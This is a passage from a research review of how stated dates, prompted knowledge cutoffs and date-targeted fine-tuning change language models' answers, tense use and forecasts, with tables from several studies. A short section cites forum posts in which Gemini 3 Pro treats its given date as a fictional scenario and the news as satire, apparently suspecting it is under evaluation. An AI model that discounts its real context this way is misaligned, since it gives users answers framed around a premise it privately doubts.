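The cue's position should vary too. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models under every date of 2024, but always put the date in the same format and place, so the results may not hold for dates elsewhere in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues varied the position of a warning in their training chats. For egregious claims, the warning reduced belief slightly more at the start of the user's message than at the start of the reply.

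Matching the amount of information is hardest when comparing prompting with fine-tuning. A prompt may contain one description and one label, while SDF uses thousands of documents that could each have a label. Researchers can give both methods the same documents, as Lampinen and colleagues did, or vary the amount of information and see whether D changes. The labelled and unlabelled versions should differ only in the label.

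If a cue has no effect, researchers should check that the model can read it. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed 87% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 96% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Slocum and colleagues asked models whether documents with a warning were trustworthy, and the models easily recognised the documents as false. For fine-tuning, this check shows only that the model can read the warning in a prompt, not that the warning influenced what it learned in training.

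Keeping everything else fixed is difficult when a company runs the model on its own servers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Sonnet 5 for its knowledge cutoff every day. On six days it answered August 2026, and its comments averaged 82.5 characters. On the 23 days when it answered January 2026, they averaged 71.0. The company may have been running two versions under one name. A researcher who tested the model with the cue on one day and without it on another could mistake a change of version for sensitivity to the cue, so it's safer to alternate between the two conditions.

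Kaplan recommends a null test, in which researchers compare two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. Kaplan also found that letting a model reason before answering hid most of the effect of harmful fine-tuning. For dates, however, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made Llama 3.1 8B more sensitive. Researchers should therefore report whether reasoning was on, and ideally test both settings.

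### How scoring changes the result

Most of these studies use another model as a judge, and its mistakes affect S. Let θ be the true rate of the chosen answer, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (how often it recognises that answer) and q₀ its specificity (how often it correctly rejects others). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the rate that the judge will report:

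p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If the judge errs equally often with and without the cue, subtracting the two rates gives a measured sensitivity of (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × S. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. With that judge, an S of −0.70 would be measured as −0.42. Under Fiedler's formula, equal errors preserve the sign of the effect but make it look smaller, whereas Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when they are the same in both conditions. Researchers can correct for the errors by checking a sample of the judge's decisions against human labels.

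Unequal errors are worse, because they can create an effect where there is none. Suppose the true rate is 50% with and without the label, but the label leads the model to write clearer replies, which raises q₀ from 0.7 to 0.9. The measured rate then falls from 60% to 50%, giving a false S of −0.10. Fiedler found that a correction assuming equal errors for two models identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence, on a set of biology questions. The same could happen in a comparison of a prompted and a fine-tuned model if their answering styles differ.

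Discarding ambiguous answers can hide the effect of a cue as well as the effect of training, especially if the cue itself makes answers ambiguous. Suppose that without a label, a model gives 80 false answers and 20 true ones. With the label, it gives 20 false answers, 20 true ones and 60 ambiguous ones that only note that the sources disagree. S is −0.60 if the researchers count all 100 answers, but only −0.30 if they discard the ambiguous ones, because the rate of false answers with the label is then 50% instead of 20%. Reporting all three categories avoids this problem.

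Because Sutradhar and Roger fail any answer that cites the prompt, their original model's belief rate is already close to zero. A warning label could hardly lower it further, so the model would look insensitive to the label even if the label changed every answer.

If a cue makes a model refuse more often, its accuracy can fall even though its knowledge hasn't changed. Zahran and colleagues searched for dates that would disrupt the models and found that 1941 and 1963 lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy by up to about 20 points on two tests. When dates were chosen without regard to accuracy, refusals made up 61% of the answers that went from right to wrong on those tests. The model often questioned the date instead of attempting the task.

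### The December test and the day-of-the-month test

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Some suggested that it had learned from its training data that people do less work at the end of the year. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task under two system prompts, one setting the month as May and the other as December. In results quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the mean answer length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 answers in each group and a p-value below 0.00000023. Lynch's post gave no unit, but press reports gave the lengths in characters. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported the 5% difference but described the training-data explanation as "not proven".

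The AI researcher Ian Arawjo could not reproduce the result with a sample of 240 (Science Times, 2023). Arawjo also objected that Lynch should not have used a t-test because the lengths were not normally distributed. This objection is weak for samples of 477, because the average length of many answers is approximately normal even when individual lengths are not. Miller makes the same point about test scores. The failed replication matters more. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630, so if Arawjo collected 240 answers per month on a similar task, the test should have detected an effect of the same size about 95% of the time.

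Even if Lynch's difference was real, it came from one task and one pair of system prompts, so it can't show that December makes answers shorter in general. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later found that accuracy varied with the date but showed no consistent trend over the year, with a median correlation of 0.02. Dates that helped one model were no more likely than chance to help another. Their study didn't measure length, but Zahran and colleagues found that answers to the same question differed in length by an average of 5% to 27% between two dates, depending on the model. Some of those differences would cancel out in an average like Lynch's. A better test would use many tasks and several dates in each month, then compare the gap between May and December with the gaps between other pairs of dates.

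In an informal test posted on a web forum, changing the day of the month had a much larger effect. GPT-4.1 was asked whether the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December were Nazis, with no year given. The probability of "yes" was 100% for the 7th but only 20% for the 12th, so S was 0.80. Most people would assume that the question meant the most recent December. The post's author suggested that the model was filling in 1941, because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December that year, though word association could also explain the result.

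GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, gave about 50% for both days but much less for the 4th, which the Pearl Harbor explanation does not predict. The author had run few systematic tests. Asking about all 31 days, in several wordings, would show whether the answer for the 7th is unusual or whether answers vary just as much between days with no famous event.

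## Telling a model what year it is

A system prompt often states the date, and a model can repeat it when asked. It is harder to tell whether the date changes anything else. A person who learns that the year is 2041 will also write about 2035 in the past tense and assume that a phone bought in 2035 is out of warranty. A model might give the right year without doing either. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by measuring which year a model treats as current, through direct questions and through verb tense, and then trying to change both results.

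### Asking for the year and reading it from the verb

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues use ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story about the current year, starting with the current year." They average the model's most probable answers to these prompts and round the result to a whole year. Base models, which have had only pre-training, are poor at following instructions, so the researchers give them unfinished texts to complete, such as "Today, the year is".

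The associative current year comes from the way a model continues "In [year] there". After "In 1960 there", the next word is nearly always "was" or "were". After "In 2045 there", it is more likely to be "will". The associative year is the first year y for which

p_y(past) < p_y(future)

where "past" combines the probabilities of "was" and "were", and "future" those of "is", "are" and "will". The present tense counts with the future because "In 2025 there is" could go on to mention an election later that year. If a model gives the past tense 50% and the others 42% for 2022, but 40% and 52% for 2023, its associative year is 2023.

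Across 13 base models, the associative year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. An earlier method, which finds the date whose version of a text the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. Tense is therefore useful for estimating a cutoff that a developer hasn't published. Asking the model is less reliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gives its cutoff as April 2024, while Anthropic gives January 2025.

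One crossing point says little about the rest of the years, so van Adrichem and colleagues also use a cross-entropy score. For a target year c and a range of N years, it amounts to

score = −(1/N) Σ_y log p_y(correct tense)

The correct tense is past for years before c, and present or future from c onwards. Suppose the target year c is 2041 and the year in the sentence is 2030. The model gives "was" and "were" a combined 9% and the other three words 81%. Scaled to add up to 100%, these become 10% and 90%. The correct tense is past, so 2030 adds −log 0.10, or 2.3, to the sum. If the percentages were reversed, it would add only 0.1. A model that split its probability evenly between the two groups of words for every year would score 0.69, so a score above 0.69 is worse than having no preference.

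### Where the two years come from

Van Adrichem and colleagues could trace both years to their sources in OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes the training data. Pre-training has two stages with different data, and the researchers counted how often each tense followed the exact words "In [year] there" in samples from both. The most common tense switches from past to present or future at 2020 in the first stage's data and at 2024 in the second's. The associative years of the two models they studied also rose between the stages, from 2021 and 2022 to 2023 and 2024, and hardly changed during later fine-tuning.

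The declarative year, meaning the year a model gives when asked, barely exists before fine-tuning. After pre-training, the ten answers from OLMo 2 1B averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of about 6%. After fine-tuning on instructions and answers, all ten were 2023, with a probability of 60%. To see why, the researchers removed every training example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. Fine-tuned on that data, the model answered 2021 each time, with a probability of 19%. Apparently, learning to follow instructions makes the answers agree, and the years in the fine-tuning data determine which year they give.

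The two measures also depend on different parts of the network. In OLMo 2 7B, a single direction in the activations at the year's last token controls the tense. Replacing the value along that direction with the value from a sentence about another year changes the verb to fit that year. The researchers found nothing similar for direct questions. When they disabled a few layers at a time, the layers that mattered changed with the wording, for example between "current year" and "date today".

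### Trying to move both

For the main prompting test, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B with the system prompt "The current year is 2023". They then replaced 2023 with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year matched the prompt for 94.6% of these targets, and the associative year for 1.7%. For a version fine-tuned without a system prompt, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. A table comparing more models lists 94.0% and 2.0% for the first version and 51.3% and 1.1% for the second, differences of one or two target years each.

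The 1.7% understates how well the prompt works for realistic dates. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt stated, so the prompt failed completely for years like 1950 and 2200. Only 12 of the 351 targets lie in that range, and all six matches must be among them. One match would occur even if the prompt had no effect, but six suggest that it can move the tense by a few years. Someone using this model shortly after its cutoff needs a shift of about that size.

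To test fine-tuning, the researchers added a constant to the years in the fine-tuning data. With a shift of 200, for example, 2023 becomes 2223. They trained eight models with different shifts and gave them no date in the prompt.

They also edited the weights directly with two existing methods. They used ROME, which rewrites a single fact, to target the declarative year, and MEMIT, which rewrites many associations at once, to target the links between years and tenses. The MEMIT edit used sentences that began with phrases like "During 2035 he" so that it didn't train on the test sentence. Each cell below gives the declarative year first and the associative year second.

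| Target | Year in the system prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit for the declarative year | Edit for tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
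| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning moved the declarative year to within a year of the target in every case. The associative year matched the target only for 2029, which prompting also matched. Van Adrichem and colleagues still call fine-tuning slightly more promising than prompting, because it brought the associative year within three years of the target for 2017, 2029 and 2041. The 2017 result is weak evidence for this, because that model gave 2020, as did the models trained towards 1988, 2005 and 2008.

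The model fine-tuned for 2041 has a cross-entropy score of 1.24, far worse than the 0.69 of an even split, even though it misses its target by only one year. By definition, the past tense had at least half the probability for every year before 2040, so none of those years can score above 0.69. For the overall average to reach 1.24, the years from 2041 to 2250 must average about 1.6, which means a probability of roughly 20% for the correct tense. The model must therefore have gone back to the past tense for many years that should have been in its future. The models for 2029 and 2058 also score worse than an even split, at 0.81 and 1.52. Fine-tuning seems to have taught these models to use the past tense for more years without giving them a new dividing line between past and future.

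The edit for tense produced a clean dividing line within six years of every target, with scores of 0.10 or less, but the edited models still gave the year as 2022 or 2023. The edit for the declarative year had the opposite result. Slocum and colleagues' edits to single facts were similarly narrow.

### Results in other models

Most of these results come from a model with one billion parameters. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the prompting test, which needs no training, on a larger OLMo 2 model and on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. The figures are the share of the 351 targets that each measure matched exactly.

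| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot reliably move the associative year, and the table's results are consistent with that. But the claim that prompting leaves it nearly unchanged holds for only some of the models. A model that ignored the date would match one target in 351, or 0.3%, as the smallest Qwen model did. Qwen3.5 27B matched 187 of the 351, so the stated year must have moved its verbs by decades in many cases.

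Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because the 9B model did hardly better than the smallest one. In two models, the associative year matched more often than the declarative year, which is unexpected if the declarative year is easier to change. The scoring may be part of the reason, because the declarative year is an average over ten prompts, several of which ask for a story or a summary, and one stray answer can move the average off the target. Exact matching also gives no credit for a near miss on either measure, so a model whose verbs always switched one year late would score zero.

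### Whether tense measures the present

The tense test is arguably fair. A writer in 2041 should continue "In 2035 there" with "was", so a model that is told it is 2041 and writes "will" has not applied the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar switch with other openings, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically", and with the verb placed before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in [year]". The verb-first check is weaker evidence, because the past and present versions both became more probable towards the cutoff and much less probable after it. That pattern may partly reflect how often the training data mentions each year.

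The main difficulty is that the sentence fragment has no author or date of writing. A system prompt that gives the year as 2041 describes the conversation, but the fragment could come from a text written in 2023, so it is not an error for the model to continue it as part of such a text.

A model also doesn't need any idea of the present to produce the switch. The table of counts from OLMo 2's training data has an associative year of 2024, even though it doesn't represent the present. The model may have stored a preferred tense for each year, much as it stores a capital for each country. Van Adrichem and colleagues compare the mechanism to recalling a fact. In early layers, they could control the tense with activations taken from numbers in sums, such as the 1789 in "999 − 1 + 1789 is". In those layers, the direction they found therefore seems to encode something about the number, which the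 model uses as a date only in later layers.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) shows that a year in a sentence can by itself change the fact a model recalls. Given "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", a model should answer Real Madrid, and with 2020 it should answer Juventus. In four models with about 8 billion parameters, the year affected the answer by two routes. It changed the model's representation of the player, and the last token before the answer also drew on the year directly. Neither route involves today's date. If the model chooses between "was" and "will" for an event in 2035 in a similar way, telling it that the year is 2041 doesn't contradict anything it looks up. The model would have to compare 2035 with 2041 while computing a single token, without writing out any reasoning first.

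A test by Van Adrichem and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. Four OLMo 2 models favored the past tense for every event, including those after the cutoff. If the tense depended on a general sense of the present, the future tense should have been more likely for those later events, at least where the model had learned their dates. The wording may have hidden such an effect, though, since "During the…" usually opens an account of a past event.

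They also asked for the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as the Summer Olympics. Base models named the right one for 4% of the prompts and an older one for 81%. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54% of the time. Van Adrichem and colleagues take both failures as a reason to prefer verb tense. But one would also expect these failures if the models have no single current year that they use across tasks.

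### Other signs of the present

Some measures don't use verbs. *The Other Mind* (2025) asked models to rate how similar pairs of years are, and found that the larger models' ratings were organised around a reference point in time. *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gives the model a current date and checks whether similarity ratings peak there and fall off in both directions. If the peak follows the stated date, the prompt has changed more than the answer to a direct question. However, the test's instruction makes the date relevant to the task, which a system prompt usually doesn't do.

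Fine-tuning can also shift an indirect sign of the period when the training text contains many examples of it. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about two thousand passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A separate model that estimates when a text was written then gave the fine-tuned model's prose almost the same dates as real books of the time. The shifted instruction data gave OLMo 2 much less to learn from. It contains past-tense sentences about years that the model would otherwise place in the future, but the data was not selected for those sentences, and they have to outweigh all the dated sentences in pre-training. A fairer test of fine-tuning would use thousands of varied documents written as if in 2041, as in synthetic document finetuning.

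The reasoning that larger models produce before answering can show how they treat the date. The forum post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes using Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, to edit a newsletter. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, which was described in the summary of the model's reasoning as a "purely fictional scenario". Another post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, describes the same behavior in February 2026. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had suspected that the news reports from 2026 were "alternate reality or satire".

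These are individual chats with one model, but they support van Adrichem and colleagues' conclusion without relying on tense, because the model gave up-to-date answers while treating the date as a premise. They also point to a gap in the tense test, since a model that treats 2026 as hypothetical might still choose all the right verbs.

A change in a model's answers does not by itself show that the model treats the date it is given as the present. Zahran and colleagues tried 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a computer with a faulty clock might supply. Both dates come before every tested model's cutoff, yet they affected accuracy about as much as random dates from 2024 to 2026 did. The questions had nothing to do with time, so these effects look more like those that any change of wording can cause.

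Developers can also tell the model when its knowledge ends. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, dated April 2026, gives the end of January 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff. It instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the current date. A prompt with only "The current year is 2041" leaves the model to infer that its knowledge is old.

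### A test that would settle it

Qwen3.5 27B is a good model to start with, because it always repeats the stated year and its verbs match that year about half the time. Researchers could keep the system prompt the same and give the unfinished sentence an author and a date, for instance by asking for the next word of a news report written today. They could run the test with and without reasoning, and measure how far each answer is from the target as well as counting exact matches. Years shortly after the cutoff need a separate score because they are the ones that matter in use.

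The same models should also answer questions that depend on the date but don't ask for it, such as whether a five-year warranty from 2035 is still valid. As a control, some prompts should mention 2041 only as the setting of a novel, which should not change the answers.

If the verbs and the warranty answers both follow the stated date once the sentence has an author writing at a known time, the low scores on "In [year] there" come mostly from an ambiguous test. If the warranty answers follow the date but the verbs still switch near the cutoff, the model can use the date when a task requires it but has kept its old associations between years and tenses. If both stay near the cutoff even when the model can reason before answering, and it still gives the right year when asked, Van Adrichem and colleagues' conclusion would hold in its strongest form.

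## Getting a model to answer as of a chosen year

A language model's training text spans many years and contains several answers to a question like "Who is the current prime minister of Japan?", each correct when it was written. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, answers Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2025) shows that the model has also learned about his successor, Fumio Kishida. Users can get the answer for a chosen year by naming the year in the prompt or training the model towards it. Either way, the model only has to select among facts it has already learned. Economists who test a model's forecasts on past events need it to answer as if it had never learned what happened later, which is much harder to achieve.

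### A date on every training text

Most training text comes without a date, so "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers" simply contradict each other. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, call the result averaging, because the model ends up with low confidence in every correct answer. They put the year in front of each text, as in "year: 2014". Instead of P(y | x; θ), the model learns

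P(y | t, x; θ)

where x is a sentence with a gap, y is the missing text and t is the year. The two sentences about James no longer conflict, and a year in front of a question can select between them.

Dhingra and colleagues trained T5, a Google model with about 740 million parameters, on a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018. They tested it on filling in blanks whose answers depend on the year, such as the club a footballer plays for. They scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100. For 2010 to 2018, the model trained on articles with their dates scored 29.6, and one trained on the same articles without dates scored 28.1. Nine separate models, one for each year, scored 28.5 with nine times as many weights in total.

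The gain is small partly because dates help with some facts more than others. The undated model did better on facts that stayed true for a long time, and the yearly models did better on facts that changed within five years. The dated model was a compromise between them. Dates made no real difference to a model with 110 million parameters but added 2.1 points to one with 11 billion. They also made updating easier, because Dhingra and colleagues could add new years to the dated model in a thirtieth of the training steps of a full retraining, without losing older facts.

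### Training on one year's answers

Developers usually start from a model that somebody else trained on undated text. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tried to adjust such a model to answer as of a chosen year. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, such as which team won the Europa League, a European football competition. Each question had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. When the questions gave no date, Llama 2 70B's answers best matched those of 2019, three years before its cutoff.

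For an answer â and a target year j, the target-year F1 compares â with that year's correct answer a_j:

F^j(â) = F1(â, a_j) = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in â that appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of words in the correct answer that appear in â. The decayed F1 also gives partial credit for answers from other years i:

F^j_decay(â) = max_i [F^i(â) × 0.8^|i − j|], for i from 2000 to 2023

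Eintracht Frankfurt won the Europa League in 2022. The answer "Frankfurt" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its target-year F1 is 0.67. "Chelsea", the 2019 winner, has a target-year F1 of 0 but a decayed F1 of 0.8³, or 0.51. "Sevilla" has a decayed F1 of 0.8, because Sevilla won in 2023 as well as in 2020 and the formula treats later years like earlier ones. A model with a 2022 cutoff can only have learned of the 2020 win. A third score, the maximum F1, gives full credit for an answer that was right in any year.

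The prompt ended each question with "as of year 2022, the answer is" and included five examples with answers from 2022. For fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and no dates in the text. They chose questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly for that year, so that training would bring out known facts instead of teaching new ones. In an adaptive version, they trained the model to state the year of the latest answer it seemed to know for each question, then give that answer. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100.

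| Llama 2 70B | Target-year F1 for 2022 | Decayed F1 for 2022 | Maximum F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated question | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| Prompt for 2022 | 27.4 | 40.3 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 40.7 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 40.0 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning raised target-year F1 for 2022 from 17.2 to 27.9, the 62% gain that the paper highlights. Prompting gained 59%, so there was little reason to prefer fine-tuning for that year. The gap was wider for 2021, with fine-tuning scoring 29.2 and prompting 25.9, up from 19.8 without a date. Even the best scores are low. The fine-tuned model's target-year F1 is only about half its maximum F1, so many of its answers were still right for some other year.

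Fine-tuning also worked for the more distant past. A model trained on answers from 2010 scored up to 2.8 times as high for that year as the original model. It was easiest to get the model to answer as of 2019, probably because less text about 2021 and 2022 existed when Meta collected the training data.

Govindan and colleagues got similar results on these questions without any training. They ran a short text such as "2022" through the model, scaled up the activations and added them to those for the undated question. On a smaller set of questions, this raised scores by up to 10 points over asking without a date and 5 points over naming the year in the question. They picked that smaller set because Llama 2 7B could already partly answer the questions, which favours any method that works by selecting among answers the model can already give.

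### How some answers move the others

The training and test questions in *Set the Clock* come from different Wikipedia pages, so the fine-tuned model could not repeat answers it had seen. The training answers have little in common except their year. The model could lower its loss by learning each of the 5,000 answers separately, but a general preference for facts from 2022 would lower it on all of them at once, and models easily learn shared patterns of this kind during training.

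Two controls support this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model on answers from random years, its answers did not shift towards recent years, so learning the question format was not enough to cause the shift. Training on Natural Questions, a dataset of general questions, shifted the model towards 2017, perhaps because much of the information in it dates from around then. Ordinary fine-tuning data can therefore unintentionally change which year a model's answers come from.

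A model can make the same inference from a prompt. Five examples with 2022 answers raised the score to 27.6 when the prompt didn't mention the year, slightly higher than when it did. Naming the year alongside examples whose answers don't change, such as the capital of France, raised it only to 24.4. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that different signs of which year a model treats as current can change separately, so fine-tuning a model to favor one year's facts need not change what it treats as the present, although Zhao and colleagues describe fine-tuning as adjusting the model's internal sense of time.

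A user might still ask a model trained to answer as of 2010 who held an office in 2015. Zhao and colleagues put only undated questions to their fine-tuned models, so their results don't show whether such a model would follow the year in the question. The training loss doesn't show this either, because "answer for 2010" and "answer for 2010 unless the question names another year" fit undated training questions equally well. The stable maximum F1 also doesn't show whether the model can still produce another year's answer on request. Dhingra and colleagues' training data paired different years with different answers, which encouraged their model to follow the stated year. Adding some dated questions to the fine-tuning data might have the same effect. To test whether fine-tuned models follow the stated year, one could ask them and the original model the same questions with "as of 2015" added.

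Naming a year also works less well for gradual changes in opinion. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models, including GPT-5.4, could predict how people in 72 countries answered survey questions in an earlier and a later year. When opinion had moved at least moderately between the two surveys, both predictions were closer to the same survey in 80% to 87% of cases, and each was closest to its own year in only 9% to 15%. For example, Canadian attitudes to abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 70B predicted similar answers for both years. A model's training text may state many times who led Canada in 1999 without reporting how opinion was distributed then.

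### Telling a model to ignore later events

A prompted cutoff is an instruction to answer as though the model's knowledge ended on a certain date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o with three kinds of question. On facts that had changed, such as who is president, the instruction worked about 82.5% of the time. On words with new meanings, such as "TikTok", which should mean the sound of a clock with a cutoff around 2010, it worked about 70% of the time. On events that depended on another event after the cutoff, it worked only 19.2% of the time. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 came after the cutoff.

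For questions about the president or the meaning of "TikTok", the model only has to select an older answer it has already learned. For the last kind of question, such as the one about the Olympics, it has to identify that its answer depends on the pandemic and then infer what people would have expected without it. Models trained to reason did better on this kind of question, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%.

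Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the results by having the model restate its cutoff in one sentence and then recall a relevant fact with its date. On the dependent events, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 51% to 66%. Telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%, perhaps because reasoning brought up the later events. These percentages depend heavily on the setup. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o scored 14% in Gao and colleagues' study and 57% in Asai and colleagues', both by Gao and colleagues' measure, which counts any change of answer as success. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

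In another test, Asai and colleagues asked whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% with both recall steps. But "no" was the right answer under every cutoff, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The test also needs events from before the cutoff, for which the right answer is "yes".

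Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, measured leakage, meaning the use of facts that nobody could have verified before the stated date. If a model lists n claims, its leakage for that question is

L = (number of claims verifiable only after the cutoff) / n

so one such claim among five gives 0.2. For questions with a single answer, L is either 0 or 1. In one task, they took about 300 unpredictable events, such as disasters, and asked for the exact date while telling the model that "today" was a week, a month or a year earlier. They counted only events whose dates the model could recall when no cutoff applied.

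| Leakage on dates of events | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the date only | 67.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o, told not to use later information | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the date only | 97.4% | 96.6% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, told not to use later information | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked to check its answer | 20.0% | 7.1% | 3.8% |

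Leakage fell as the cutoff moved further from the event, and Asai and colleagues saw the same trend with the basic instruction. However, the questions make the task harder than necessary. For example, "What was the exact date when the Costa Concordia cruise ship ran aground" implies that the accident has happened, which contradicts the instruction. In the printed example, the stated date is two weeks after the accident, so the right answer would not be a leak.

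Avoiding leakage can also make answers worse. When Liu and colleagues asked for share prices a year ahead, they counted an answer as a leak if it was within 3% of the real price. The instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage from 87% to 7%, but the average distance between its forecasts and human analysts' rose from 72 to 491. When the task was to list notable research papers from before a date, the instruction raised GPT-4o's leakage from 82% to 86%.

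### Forecasts under a false date

Leakage is harder to see when the model gives a probability. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance on 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The outcomes of about 200 questions were known before the cutoffs of all nine models, and the other outcomes became known afterward. The researchers told every model to use only knowledge from before January 2023.

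They used the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For an event that happens, a 90% forecast scores 0.01 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. If the instruction had worked, the models should have scored equally well on both groups of questions, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap in scores. It closed 91% of the gap in business but 33% in politics, where the outcomes had received far more coverage.

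To check whether the later questions were just harder, Li and colleagues used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could know about. Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem, since about 98% of it didn't refer to later events. The gap was also larger for reasoning models than for the others, 0.086 against 0.064. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured whether an answer changed, because a forecast can change and still be more accurate than it could be without knowledge of later events.

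In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) test for leakage without needing events from after the cutoff. They give a model real US figures for interest rates, growth and inflation, and ask for a forecast one year ahead. One prompt gives the true date of the figures, such as 15 May 2005, and the other gives a false one, 15 February 2030. Both prompts tell the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the figures provided. A model that obeys has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should have the same distribution.

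Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts under each prompt for 80 dates. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed for all three economic variables, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. Under the true date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts. Under the 2030 date, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation. With the figures for May 2021, they forecast higher growth under the true date because they identified the recovery from the pandemic.

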